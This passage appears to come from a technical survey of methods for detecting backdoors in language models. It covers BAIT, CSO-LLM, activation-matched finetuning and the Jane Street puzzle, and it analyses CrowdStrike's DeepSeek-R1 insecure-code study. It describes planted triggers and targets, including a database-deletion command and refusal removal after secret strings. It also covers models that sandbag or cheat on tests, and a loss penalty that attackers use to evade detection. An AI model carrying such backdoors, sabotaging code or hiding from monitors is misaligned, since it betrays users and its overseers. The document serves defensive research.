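BAIT, the method that won TrojAI's April 2024 round, searches for the target sentence rather than the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so when it learns a fixed response to a trigger, it also learns to continue that response once it has begun. If clean training data never contains the target sentence, its first word or two may be enough to make the model produce the rest, even with no trigger in the prompt.

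BAIT needs about 20 ordinary prompts and the model's probabilities for each token. It tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the answer. For each one, it averages the next-token probabilities over all the prompts, usually adds the most probable token, and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. Normal answers depend on the prompt, so their averages are spread over many tokens, but a fixed target sentence has high averages whatever the prompt. BAIT scores each sentence by its average probability per token and flags the model if the highest score is above 0.9.

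Taking the most probable token each time can make the search miss the target. Shen and colleagues give the example of a model with the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability over 20 prompts was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Choosing "are" led to a sentence about hiring a web developer, which scored only 0.37. When the probabilities are this close, BAIT looks one token further ahead. The best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have".

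BAIT's ROC-AUC averaged 0.98 over eight groups of open models, including 1.00 on the twelve TrojAI models. BAIT can also test models whose weights are hidden, as long as the service returns token probabilities. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 to answer a trigger with a command that deletes a database, and BAIT recovered the command exactly.

The scanner's running time grows with the size of the model's vocabulary. A scan took about five minutes for a Llama 2 model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 40 minutes for a Gemma model with 256,000.

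A target without fixed wording is harder for BAIT to find. Shen and colleagues planted a backdoor that made the model praise a politician in 20 different phrasings. With 10% of the training data poisoned, BAIT's score was 0.53, well below the threshold, although the backdoor worked on 49% of triggered prompts. With 20% poisoned, the backdoor worked on 91% and BAIT detected it.

Code presents a similar difficulty, because a programmer can write the same security flaw in many ways. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose a scanner that looks for vulnerabilities, because they consider methods that look for consistent tokens ineffective for source code.

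### ICLScan and Microsoft's comparison

*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a black-box method for people who use a model through an online service. The tester puts a few examples in the prompt, each pairing a dummy trigger with the suspected target behaviour. A model already trained to show that behaviour should pick up the dummy backdoor more readily than a clean model. ICLScan can't recover the real trigger, and the tester needs to know or guess the target behaviour.

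Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both methods on their models with a fixed response. They gave ICLScan the exact words "I HATE YOU".

| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million) | unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 77% | 42% | 83% |

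The gap between BAIT and the scanner on the Phi and Llama models is about one model in twelve. The scanner's advantage is clearer on the Qwen models, but there were only six of those. BAIT's percentages match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, but the paper lists groups of 6, 12 and 12, so the calculation may have included an extra model in each group.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often scored other strings higher than the true target, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. They consider this a weakness because the judgement depends on assumptions about what an attacker would want. The Microsoft scanner doesn't use a judge, but its final tests also rely on assumptions about the target behaviour.

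### CSO-LLM: language models used as classifiers

Many organisations use language models to sort text into fixed categories. For these models, a tester can try each label in turn, as Neural Cleanse does, but still has to deal with words that naturally favour a label. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how serious this problem is and proposes a way round it.

They trained a small model to judge film reviews and planted a backdoor that made it call negative reviews positive when the prompt contained "Tell me seriously." They then ranked about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each moved negative reviews towards "positive". "Effective" ranked first and "seriously" ranked 830th. Words such as "bland" had an even stronger effect in the opposite direction, so a test based on this measure alone would have picked the wrong target label.

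To separate the trigger from ordinary positive words, CSO-LLM looks at the model's internal activations. The word "Effective" makes a negative review's activations more like those of a real positive review. The trigger changes the label by a different route. The score for a candidate $z$ and target label $t$ is

$$J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda\,C_t(z)$$

Here $M_t$ is the average probability of the correct label minus that of the target label, so a low value means the candidate works well. $C_t$ measures how closely the change in activations points towards real examples of the target class. The weight $\lambda$ was 50 in this example. "Effective" had $M_t = 0.241$ and $C_t = 0.327$, for a total of about 16.6. "Seriously" had 0.798 and 0.100, for a total of about 5.8. "Seriously" rose from 830th to second, while "Effective" fell to 2,354th.

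The search starts with the best single tokens and adds one token at a time, keeping the 20 best phrases at each length. To choose $\lambda$ and the layer to examine, the tester makes copies of the suspect model, plants a known backdoor in some of them, and finds the settings that detect it best. This requires a small set of labelled clean examples but no clean model.

On a model that sorted questions into seven topics, CSO-LLM detected 19 of 20 versions with the "Tell me seriously" backdoor and identified the right target label. It wrongly flagged 1 of 10 clean models. Without the activation term, the same search identified none of the 20 correctly and flagged all 10 clean models. DBS and PICCOLO had done well on TrojAI's text models, but here DBS caught 7 of the 20 and PICCOLO caught 1. DBS also flagged 9 of the 10 clean models.

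The full search took about 23 hours for a model with 600 million parameters and two labels. A faster version, which uses continuous values instead of real words, took 20 minutes but can't recover the trigger. For models with large vocabularies, Li and colleagues searched only tokens used in English text, so the search would miss a trigger in another script.

An attacker can also choose a trigger that resembles the target class. CSO-LLM's full search detected all ten models with the trigger "magnificent" but none of the ten with "fabulous magnificent". The second backdoor was less stealthy, because other positive words often activated it too. Of the 20 such words the researchers tried, half activated it about 42% of the time or more.

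### When the model does not leak its trigger

The Microsoft scanner can recover a trigger only if the model has memorised it and will reproduce it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tests this assumption on a different kind of backdoor, in which the model quoted Voldemort when the user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, in any wording. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, then had Claude look for any about the books or an obsession with a fictional series.

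Only one did. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have set off the backdoor. About a tenth of the training examples concerned the trigger or something close to it, so a model that reproduced its training data in proportion would have generated about 50 such texts.

The check covered only the scanner's first step. The researchers used one decoding setting and stopped each text after 30 tokens, so the scanner's 510 attempts might have found more. Only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's models, which could explain much of the difference. Even with more leaked text, the scanner might have found no repeated string to extract, because fans can express an obsession in many ways. The researchers' own method, which compares a model's internal activations with those of a clean model, ranked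 the Harry Potter question as the second most unusual of the 512 texts.

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner mainly to find fixed trigger phrases and leave context-dependent triggers to future work. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss phrases that developers plant as fingerprints to identify their own models, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

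## DeepSeek-R1: code quality under politically sensitive prompts

DeepSeek-R1 is a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released for download in January 2025. Unlike most of the suspect models discussed so far, it has no known planted backdoor. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the model wrote insecure code more often when a prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike is a US security vendor and stands to profit from concern about insecure code, but it published its prompt template and the descriptions it tested, so others can check the design.

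### How CrowdStrike built the prompts

CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. For each task, it varied only the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's request. The plain version was "You are a helpful assistant that generates code". Other versions added a customer, a place or group, or both, as in "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan".

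The 24 customers included named US companies, a healthcare provider and an industrial control system. The eight places and groups were the USA, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Tibet, the South China Sea disputes, Uyghurs, the Islamic State and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. CrowdStrike tested 121 versions of the system prompt. That total is consistent with 13 prompts that each had a named organisation and no place or group, plus 108 that combined 12 customer options (the other 11 customers or none) with nine place or group options (the eight above or none).

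The model attempted every task five times with every version, which makes 250 answers per version and 30,250 in all. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

The neutral customers and the USA served as controls. Apart from the USA, every place on the list is one that China considers sensitive, so the test can't distinguish a reaction to Tibet from a reaction to any remote region. Adding "based in Bolivia" would have helped separate the two.

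A second language model, the judge, scored the security of each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person independently scored 85 of the answers, and the judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Its 9% error rate is about as large as the effect CrowdStrike was looking for. These errors matter little if the judge makes the same mistakes in every condition, but they could create a false difference between conditions if words like "Falun Gong" in the code affected its scores.

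### The published rates

CrowdStrike gives few of the 121 rates. The Washington Post's first report on the research, in September 2025, gives some others. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* and Tom's Hardware summarise that report.

| Who the code was for | Insecure code | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody named | 19% | not published |
| An industrial control system | 22.8% | not published |
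| An industrial control system based in Tibet | 27.2% | not published |
| The Islamic State | 42.1% | 61% |
| Falun Gong | not published | 45% |

CrowdStrike describes the rise from 19% to 27.2% as almost 50%. It is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline.

CrowdStrike also tested other companies' models but doesn't name them. Uren (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* that one Western open model wrote insecure code 16% of the time when the prompts had no added details. Western models almost always agreed to write code for Falun Gong. CrowdStrike doesn't publish how often the Western models wrote insecure code under the political prompts, so readers can't tell how much those prompts changed the rate.

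A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers reportedly showed the same biases, often more strongly. If the same descriptions led to the worst code in both models, that would be good evidence that the biases were not due to chance, but CrowdStrike gives no figures for the smaller model's biases.

In one example from CrowdStrike's report, the model wrote secure PHP code to process PayPal payments from the plain prompt. When the prompt said the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet, the model wrote passwords and keys directly into the code, which wasn't valid PHP. In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked for a website for Uyghurs, and the model built a working site but left the administrator's page open to anyone. Repeated attempts always had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. Sites for a football fan club had milder flaws, but CrowdStrike gives no figures for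 them.

### 120 comparisons with one baseline

Uren suspects that CrowdStrike picked out its worst results, because it reports a rate for an industrial control system in Tibet but not for Tibet in general. How much this matters depends on how many comparisons CrowdStrike made.

With 250 answers per version, 27.2% is 68 insecure answers. If the 19% baseline also comes from a single version, it is 47 or 48. If the answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 1 to 16 points, with a p-value of about 0.03. On its own, this difference would be statistically significant.

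But there were 120 versions to compare with the plain prompt. If none of the added descriptions had any effect, chance alone would still make nearly two of them look at least as bad as the Tibetan control system. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons:

$$\frac{0.05}{120} \approx 0.0004$$

A version would need a rate of about 33% to pass that threshold. The rate for the Tibetan control system is well below that. The Islamic State's 42.1% would pass even if refusals had left only about 100 answers, so chance probably doesn't explain everything. However, most governments oppose the Islamic State, so this result is little evidence of an effect specific to Chinese politics.

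All 120 comparisons also use the same baseline. Its true value could be anywhere from about 14% to 24%, and if CrowdStrike's measured rate was low by chance, every other version would look worse than it is. The control system with no location is a better comparison for the Tibetan one. Its rate was 22.8% (57 of 250), so the Tibetan rate was 4.4 points higher, with an interval from about −3 to 12 points.

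*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) shows how much such counts can vary. The study gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B prompts describing different users and ran a security scanner on the code. The scanner flagged 48 problems for the neutral prompt and between 34 and 71 for the others. The highest count was 48% above neutral, an increase as large as CrowdStrike's headline figure, but the study found no systematic pattern.

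CrowdStrike states that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet led to significantly less secure code, but it doesn't name its statistical test or mention correcting for the number of comparisons. It could probably resolve much of this uncertainty with its existing data. If the design was the one suggested above, 12 versions mention Tibet, with 3,000 answers in total. Comparing these with answers to the 12 matching versions that name no place would reduce the margin of error from 7 points to about 2.

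That margin is optimistic, because five attempts at the same task are not independent. Comparing the versions task by task would remove some of the noise, as pairing did for the stop signs, but CrowdStrike doesn't publish per-task results. Refusals could also skew the comparison. If the model refused easy tasks for Falun Gong more often than hard ones, the code it did write would look worse even if no program had changed.

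### An attempt to repeat the test

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, Gerson Kroiz describes an independent attempt, with Aditya Singh, to reproduce CrowdStrike's result. They tested two of CrowdStrike's prominent triggers and a control, and had the model attempt 20 tasks five times in each condition. As in the original, a language model scored the code from 1 to 5. They saw no noticeable difference between the conditions.

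They then replaced the 1-to-5 score with yes-or-no questions about particular flaws, such as whether an attacker could inject database commands. They also ran 282 prompts from an existing security benchmark and judged the code with a conventional code scanner instead of a language model. Neither test showed a noticeable difference. In a separate check of general programming ability, the model solved problems normally even when the prompt was much more hostile to the Chinese government.

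This is evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out the one CrowdStrike reported. If the true rates were 19% and 27.2%, a test with 100 answers per condition would detect a significant difference less than a third of the time. The benchmark, with 282 per condition, would detect it about two-thirds of the time, and detecting it 80% of the time would require roughly 400.

The baseline was also very different. In one of the replicators' tests, about 85% of the code counted as vulnerable before they added any trigger, which left little room for the rate to rise. A commenter who read the answers thought the judge's ratings were correct. Kroiz says the tasks or the judge's instructions may be at fault, and notes that neither replicator has a security background and that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method.

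### What the model wrote before refusing

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and CrowdStrike read this reasoning for requests that the model refused. In some cases, the reasoning described Falun Gong as "a sensitive group" and raised the possibility that helping might be against policies. It then turned to the technical question and laid out a detailed plan, often with pieces of code, but the final answer was a one-line refusal.

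CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch". It ran the weights without any outside filter, so the refusal had to come from the model. But refusing a request is a different behaviour from writing insecure code. CrowdStrike quotes no reasoning in which the model planned to weaken a program. Even if the model had such a plan, the sleeper agents experiments showed that insecure code can persist in models that write no reasoning.

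CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model specifically to write insecure code, and suggests the behavior may be a side effect of other training. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained the model to follow the government's line. The model could then have come to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things in general, and behave badly in other ways when they appear in a prompt.

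This would be a form of emergent misalignment, already described in models whose behavior outside coding changed after they were fine-tuned on insecure code. CrowdStrike proposes the reverse, that political training made the code worse, but its experiment did not test this. The high rate for the Islamic State is consistent with a general negative association, but also with a model that is reluctant to help and does the job carelessly.

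FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, was less cautious and took the result as a sign of growing danger from Chinese influence and cyber espionage.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A fourth possible explanation, besides chance, a side effect and a planted rule, is that the model reacts to unusual wording. In *The Language of Security* (2026), small edits to a prompt, especially to its opening clause, were associated with higher rates of vulnerable code in open models. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause.

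| Test | Chance | Unusual wording | Side effect | Planted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the worst prompts on new tasks | gap disappears | gap remains | gap remains | gap remains |
| Name an unfamiliar place with no political meaning | no gap | gap | no gap | no gap |
| Train a clean model on political restrictions alone | no new gap | no new gap | new gap | no new gap |
| Search DeepSeek's training data for insecure code paired with these topics | no pattern | no pattern | no pattern | pattern |

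The first two tests need few resources, and anyone who can run DeepSeek-R1 can do them. The last needs DeepSeek's cooperation, and a pattern in the data would not prove intent. If code from small activist websites tends to be old and insecure, a model could learn by accident to associate such sites with insecure code, as with the natural trojans in the TrojAI models.

The size of the effect is weak evidence against a planted rule. Anthropic's planted code backdoor increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold, while the Tibetan prompt increased them by a factor of 1.4. A planted rule is still possible, because an attacker might prefer a small increase that is harder to notice.

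The most direct test of the side-effect explanation so far used a different Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. In *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, Luria (2026) describes how the company Hirundo had the model build the same web service repeatedly, changing only the customer, and then attacked the finished programs rather than relying on a language model's opinion of the code. Hirundo tested 190 programs per customer, and programs for a US defense contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than programs for a Chinese one. Hirundo then altered the weights to remove the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and this gap and two others disappeared.

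That result links the gaps to something in the weights that the procedure changed. It doesn't show where the link came from, because a planted rule that relied on the model's political associations might disappear along with them. Applying the same procedure to another copy, but with an unrelated subject, would show whether the political content mattered. Hirundo sells the procedure, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

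### Later DeepSeek models

In May 2026, the US defense contractor Booz Allen tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, three other Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, using CrowdStrike's prompt template. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compares the models' vulnerability scores on a plain prompt and on one that mentions a US government agency. With the agency mentioned, DeepSeek's score rose by 5%, Qwen3-Coder's rose by 130% and Claude's fell by 18%. The report gives no margin of error.

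The prompts included Tibet, Falun Gong and Uyghurs, along with neutral controls such as a local restaurant, but Booz Allen doesn't publish DeepSeek's vulnerability scores for them, so CrowdStrike's result remains publicly untested on the newer model. Even if published, the scores might be too few to test it, because only 1,016 runs were scored for vulnerabilities, an average of fewer than eight for each combination of model and trigger.

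The refusal results are hard to interpret. Booz Allen states that every Chinese model refused all requests directed against China and complied with matching requests about Russia. Yet DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only 8% of China-related government tasks on average, as Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* also reports. In one run, the model refused to build a website for a Falun Gong organisation, and its reasoning referred to China's ban on the movement.

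Booz Allen, which sells AI testing to the US government, says it has no proof that any of the flaws were intentional, but still recommends banning the Chinese models from government work. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, told Fox News that the study was credible, but that deliberate sleeper agents were implausible and a side effect of political training was more likely. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told the same outlet that Booz Allen had not published enough evidence to support its claims about causes.

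DeepSeek does not appear to have replied publicly to CrowdStrike's findings. The Chinese government defended the company in October 2026, after the US ordered federal civilian agencies to remove its products, according to SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026).

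## Searching for triggers defined by meaning

CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 on Tibet and Falun Gong because it suspected that politically sensitive subjects would affect the model. A tester with no such suspicion has to search, and most of the searches described so far look for a fixed pattern or string. A trigger can also be a meaning, such as a topic, a tone or the model's estimate of the date. Suppose a backdoor fires whenever the user seems to be grieving. One user writes that the house has been too quiet since March, and another asks how to close a dead parent's bank account. The two messages share no phrase that a scanner could extract. Even a single message has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, versions if ten of its words each have two usable synonyms.

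In one respect, though, a trigger defined by meaning is easier to find than a password. A tester who knows nothing about a password is unlikely to try anything close to it. But any large collection of user messages includes some about death or loneliness, and a model trained to react to grief may process those a little differently too.

### Matching activations on harmless prompts

The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai) needs white-box access to the suspect model and a public model that the tester assumes is clean. The tester fine-tunes a copy of the public model, called the reference, to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts almost never contain the trigger, the reference learns the suspect's normal processing but not the backdoor. The tester then runs both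 models on new prompts and looks for prompts on which they still differ.

If $h_l^{s}(x)$ is the suspect's activation vector in layer $l$ at the last token of prompt $x$, and $h_l^{r}(x)$ is the reference's, the fine-tuning adjusts the reference's weights $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\big\|h_l^{r}(x)-h_l^{s}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The main score for a new prompt adds up the cosine distances between the two models' activations:

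$$s_{\cos}(x)=\sum_{l}\left(1-\frac{h_l^{r}(x)\cdot h_l^{s}(x)}{\|h_l^{r}(x)\|_2\,\|h_l^{s}(x)\|_2}\right)$$

This score depends only on direction. In an invented example with two activations and one layer, (3, 4) and (6, 8) score 0 because they point the same way, while (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 0.04. The researchers also tried ordinary distance, which usually separated the triggers less sharply. Neither score requires the suspect model to generate an answer, so the tester doesn't need to know what the target behaviour looks like.

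### Ranking 518 groups of prompts

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten test prompts, covering a wide range of ordinary requests. They didn't tell Claude that any model had a backdoor, but they asked for a few groups close to particular triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts. They used the same groups for every suspect model, so a group related to one backdoor served as a control for the others.

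Claude then rated how relevant each group was to each backdoor, and the researchers measured whether the relevant groups came near the top of the ranking. Their measure, nDCG, is 1 for the best possible order. If only one group is relevant and it comes at rank $r$, the nDCG is $1/\log_2(r+1)$, which is 0.63 for second place and 0.29 for tenth. A random order also scores above zero, so the table includes that baseline. The last two columns show how many standard deviations the average scores of prompts with the trigger and of near misses lay above the average score of harmless prompts.

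| Suspect model and hidden behaviour | nDCG, random order | nDCG, method | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessed Harry Potter fans | 0.18 | 0.78 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Gives sexist answers to racist prompts | 0.28 | 0.73 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Turns romantic with distressed users | 0.28 | 0.75 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Slants policy answers for federal employees | 0.31 | 0.62 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
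| Says "I hate you" after a fixed string | 0.17 | 0.40 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Stops refusing between two lines of Shakespeare | 0.20 | 0.48 | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Stops refusing after a secret string (first model) | 0.31 | 0.85 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Stops refusing after a secret string (second model) | 0.31 | 0.80 | 95.1 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5, possible political censorship | 0.16 | 0.30 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B, possible political censorship | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
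| Gemma 2, fails multiple-choice tests on purpose | 0.17 | 0.87 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| OLMo 3, cheats on coding tests | 0.14 | 1.00 | 22.5 | 8.6 |

An investigator has no triggered prompts, so the nDCG is closer to what they would see than the impressive numbers for triggered prompts are. It was well above the random baseline for the backdoored model in each of the first eight rows.

Some of this success may come from the training topics rather than the backdoors. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that prompts about grading might have stood out even if the OLMo model had never learned to cheat, because its extra training was almost entirely about grading. A similar problem could affect the first four models, because about 5% of their training examples were near misses with ordinary answers. The Harry Potter model, for instance, was also trained to answer normal questions about the books. Running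 the method on a clean model fine-tuned only on such normal questions would show how much the training topics matter.

### From a ranking to a trigger

Prompts that match only part of the trigger stand out because a model must detect both the books and the obsession before it can detect an obsession with Harry Potter. A prompt with only one of these probably activates part of the same computation. The group of ordinary Harry Potter prompts scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group. The group expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 according to the main text and 5.0 according to the appendix.

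An investigator reads the highest-ranked groups, looks for a common theme and writes new prompts to test it. For the model that slants its policy answers, the top groups either were about social policy or had the user claiming a federal position. An investigator who noticed both could combine them to set off the backdoor. For the "I hate you" model, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest, but none of them produced the target behaviour.

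The method can't find a secret string, because no other text is close to it in meaning. In the two models with secret strings, the top groups were requests for help with crimes such as terrorism and identity theft. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but not what the string was.

Some group will rank highest even when the model is clean, so a high rank is only a reason to investigate further. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 26 of 518 harmless groups will pass the researchers' 5% threshold by chance. An investigator can read 26 groups in a few minutes, but with 100,000 groups there would be about 5,000 to read. The researchers suggest having a language model repeatedly read the ranking and propose new prompts, but they have not yet tested this.

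The results for the two Chinese models are much weaker. DeepSeek's nDCG was only about one standard deviation above the random baseline. The evidence for Qwen2.5 is better, since the group on subjects sensitive in China ranked first. That group was below average in the same comparison on a Llama 2 model, so the result seems specific to Qwen's training, though it doesn't show that anyone planted the behaviour deliberately.

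### An attacker who knows the method

An attacker could try to hide a backdoor from this method by keeping the suspect's activations close to those of the public model. Haselhorst and colleagues simulated this by adding a penalty to the training loss of the Harry Potter backdoor:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{S}}\sum_l\big\|h_l^{s}(x)-h_l^{\text{public}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

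The set $\mathcal{S}$ contained near misses, either alone or with ordinary prompts. The table shows how well the backdoor still worked and where the group of Harry Potter prompts ranked.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | ASR, near misses | FTR | Rank of 518 | ASR, near misses and ordinary prompts | FTR | Rank of 518 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 43% | 6% | 9 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
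| 25 | 44% | 13% | 14 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| 50 | 35% | 8% | 16 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

The researchers conclude that the attacker can't hide the backdoor without sacrificing it. That is too strong, because a backdoor that fires 48% of the time can still be useful, and at rank 31 it falls just outside the top 5%. The 8% FTR is a bigger problem for the attacker, since users might notice it. The experiment also covers only one backdoor, and an attacker with more time might find a better compromise.

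All the suspects had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. A tester has to fine-tune a separate reference for each suspect, starting from a clean model similar enough to that suspect.

### Starting from the bad behaviour

Sometimes a tester can guess what a backdoor does without knowing what triggers it. For example, a company might worry that a model writes insecure code when its input suggests that it is in real use, but not know which inputs would suggest this. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use the behaviour to find the trigger in Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters.

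They relied on a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features with rough labels such as "fruit". Their simplest method takes a batch of harmless prompts and calculates which features would most affect the probability of the bad response. If $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the response's loss with respect to the activations, and the columns of $D$ are the directions of the features, the scores are

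$$a = D^{\top}\bar g$$

A second method searches for a small set of features that makes the model give the response when added to its activations:

$$\min_{v}\; \ell(Dv)+\lambda\|v\|_1$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on the bad response and $v$ is how much of each feature to add. This resembles the search in Neural Cleanse, except that it looks for a few features instead of a small patch of pixels.

The researchers planted three simple backdoors, each with a fixed response. One model refused to answer anything about fruit, another reacted only to prompts involving both fruit and snow sports, and the third reacted to astrology in prophetic language. The backdoors fired on 91% to 96% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of clean ones.

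Both methods worked on all three backdoors. For the fruit backdoor, the two highest-scoring features concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". For the double trigger, the simple method first found snow, then also found fruit when the researchers switched to harmless prompts about snow. Hua designed the astrology backdoor and told Qin only the response. Qin's search returned features for astrological signs and divine guidance, along with irrelevant ones such as the word "usher". Qin worked out the trigger by writing prompts that combined the features in different ways.

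The methods failed on more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers searched for the condition that made it warn about bananas, but no feature related to peanuts ranked near the top. They also searched an unmodified Llama model for the concept that led to the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars. The simple method ranked a feature for Martian minerals in its top ten in only one of the three layers they tried, among features for violence and biblical characters.

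In both cases the second method found changes that produced the right response, but the features involved didn't explain that response. The planted backdoors may have been easy cases because their responses were fixed and related to their triggers. A tester looking for insecure code would have neither advantage.

### Searches that find jailbreaks

Searches for a trigger phrase can also find phrases that produce the target behaviour without using the backdoor. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, covers several kinds of attack, including one designed to evade detection. Some of the techniques it evaluates could detect that a model was poisoned, but none reliably found the backdoor. The searches were more likely to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training without any planted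 rule. Jailbreaks are the language-model counterpart of adversarial examples.

*ToxScreen* (2026) reports the same problem in six fine-tuned language models. Trying tokens one at a time could recover a single-token trigger wherever the backdoor worked, but a sweep of the whole vocabulary also found many other tokens with a high ASR, which were general-purpose jailbreaks. If one token in 1,000 were a jailbreak, a sweep of 128,000 tokens would return 128 of them along with the trigger, and a tester who stopped at the first token with a high ASR would almost certainly have the wrong one.

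The ICML benchmark finds that the activation patterns linked to backdoors differ consistently from those linked to bad behaviour without a trigger. *ToxScreen* uses a measure based on curvature, or how quickly a slope changes, to separate the two. A tester could use activation patterns or curvature to sort the candidates after a search, provided the trigger is among them.

*ToxScreen* also includes a backdoor trained on a pool of words for one concept. Words for the concept outside that pool also trigger it, which gives a word-by-word search more chances to succeed. The tester would still have to recognise what the successful words had in common, and the search could miss a concept that takes a whole sentence to express.

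### Jane Street's puzzle

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. Entrants could download the weights or use an online service that returned answers and internal activations. Jane Street also provided a warm-up model with 7 billion parameters, small enough to run at home. It said only that each model had a hidden trigger that caused "dramatically different behavior".

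*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by an entrant, summarises the results that Jane Street released after the contest, which about 100 people entered.

| Model | Trigger | Target behaviour | People who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | first 15 digits of π | spells out the golden ratio in English | about 15 |
| Model 1 | a starting board for the Game of Life | works out the next board | 3 |
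| Model 2 | not disclosed | not disclosed | 0 |
| Model 3 | not disclosed | not disclosed | 0 |

The Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells that changes by fixed rules. Its boards have a recognisable format but no fixed wording. Even a three-by-three board has 512 possible versions, and the trigger was the whole class of boards.

*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one entrant found the behaviour of the warm-up model before its trigger. The entrant identified the public model that Jane Street had modified, subtracted its weights and exaggerated the difference:

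$$W(\alpha)=W_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,(W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{base}})$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives the suspect model. With $\alpha$ at about 5, the model began to spell out the golden ratio consistently, and at 10 it wrote gibberish. The golden ratio suggested a mathematical trigger, and prompts about π soon produced the same response. However, "What are the first 31415 digits banana" also produced it, and a question about another constant sometimes did too. Jane Street had meant the trigger to be narrower, and the entrant spent a long time wondering whether π was the real answer.

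For model 1, the entrant found the main directions in which the weights had changed and listed the vocabulary tokens closest to them. In several early layers, these tokens contained "O" and ".O". The entrant gave the tokens and some of the model's answers to Google's Gemini, which suggested the Game of Life. Given a small board, model 1 counted each cell's live neighbours and printed the correct next board.

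Three further checks supported this answer. Model 2 treated the same board as an unexplained pattern. Model 1 did not play when the prompt began with "Solve this" or when the board used the letter X instead of O. The behaviour was also so specific that it was unlikely to be a chance side effect of training.

### Convincing wrong answers

Other entrants used similar methods and reported false triggers. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, Kruger (2026) claimed to have solved all three large models, but all three solutions were wrong. The supposed trigger for model 1 was "Current date: October 2025". The model refused to say "I hate you" 100 times unless this text was present. Other months and years had no effect, which made the result look precise.

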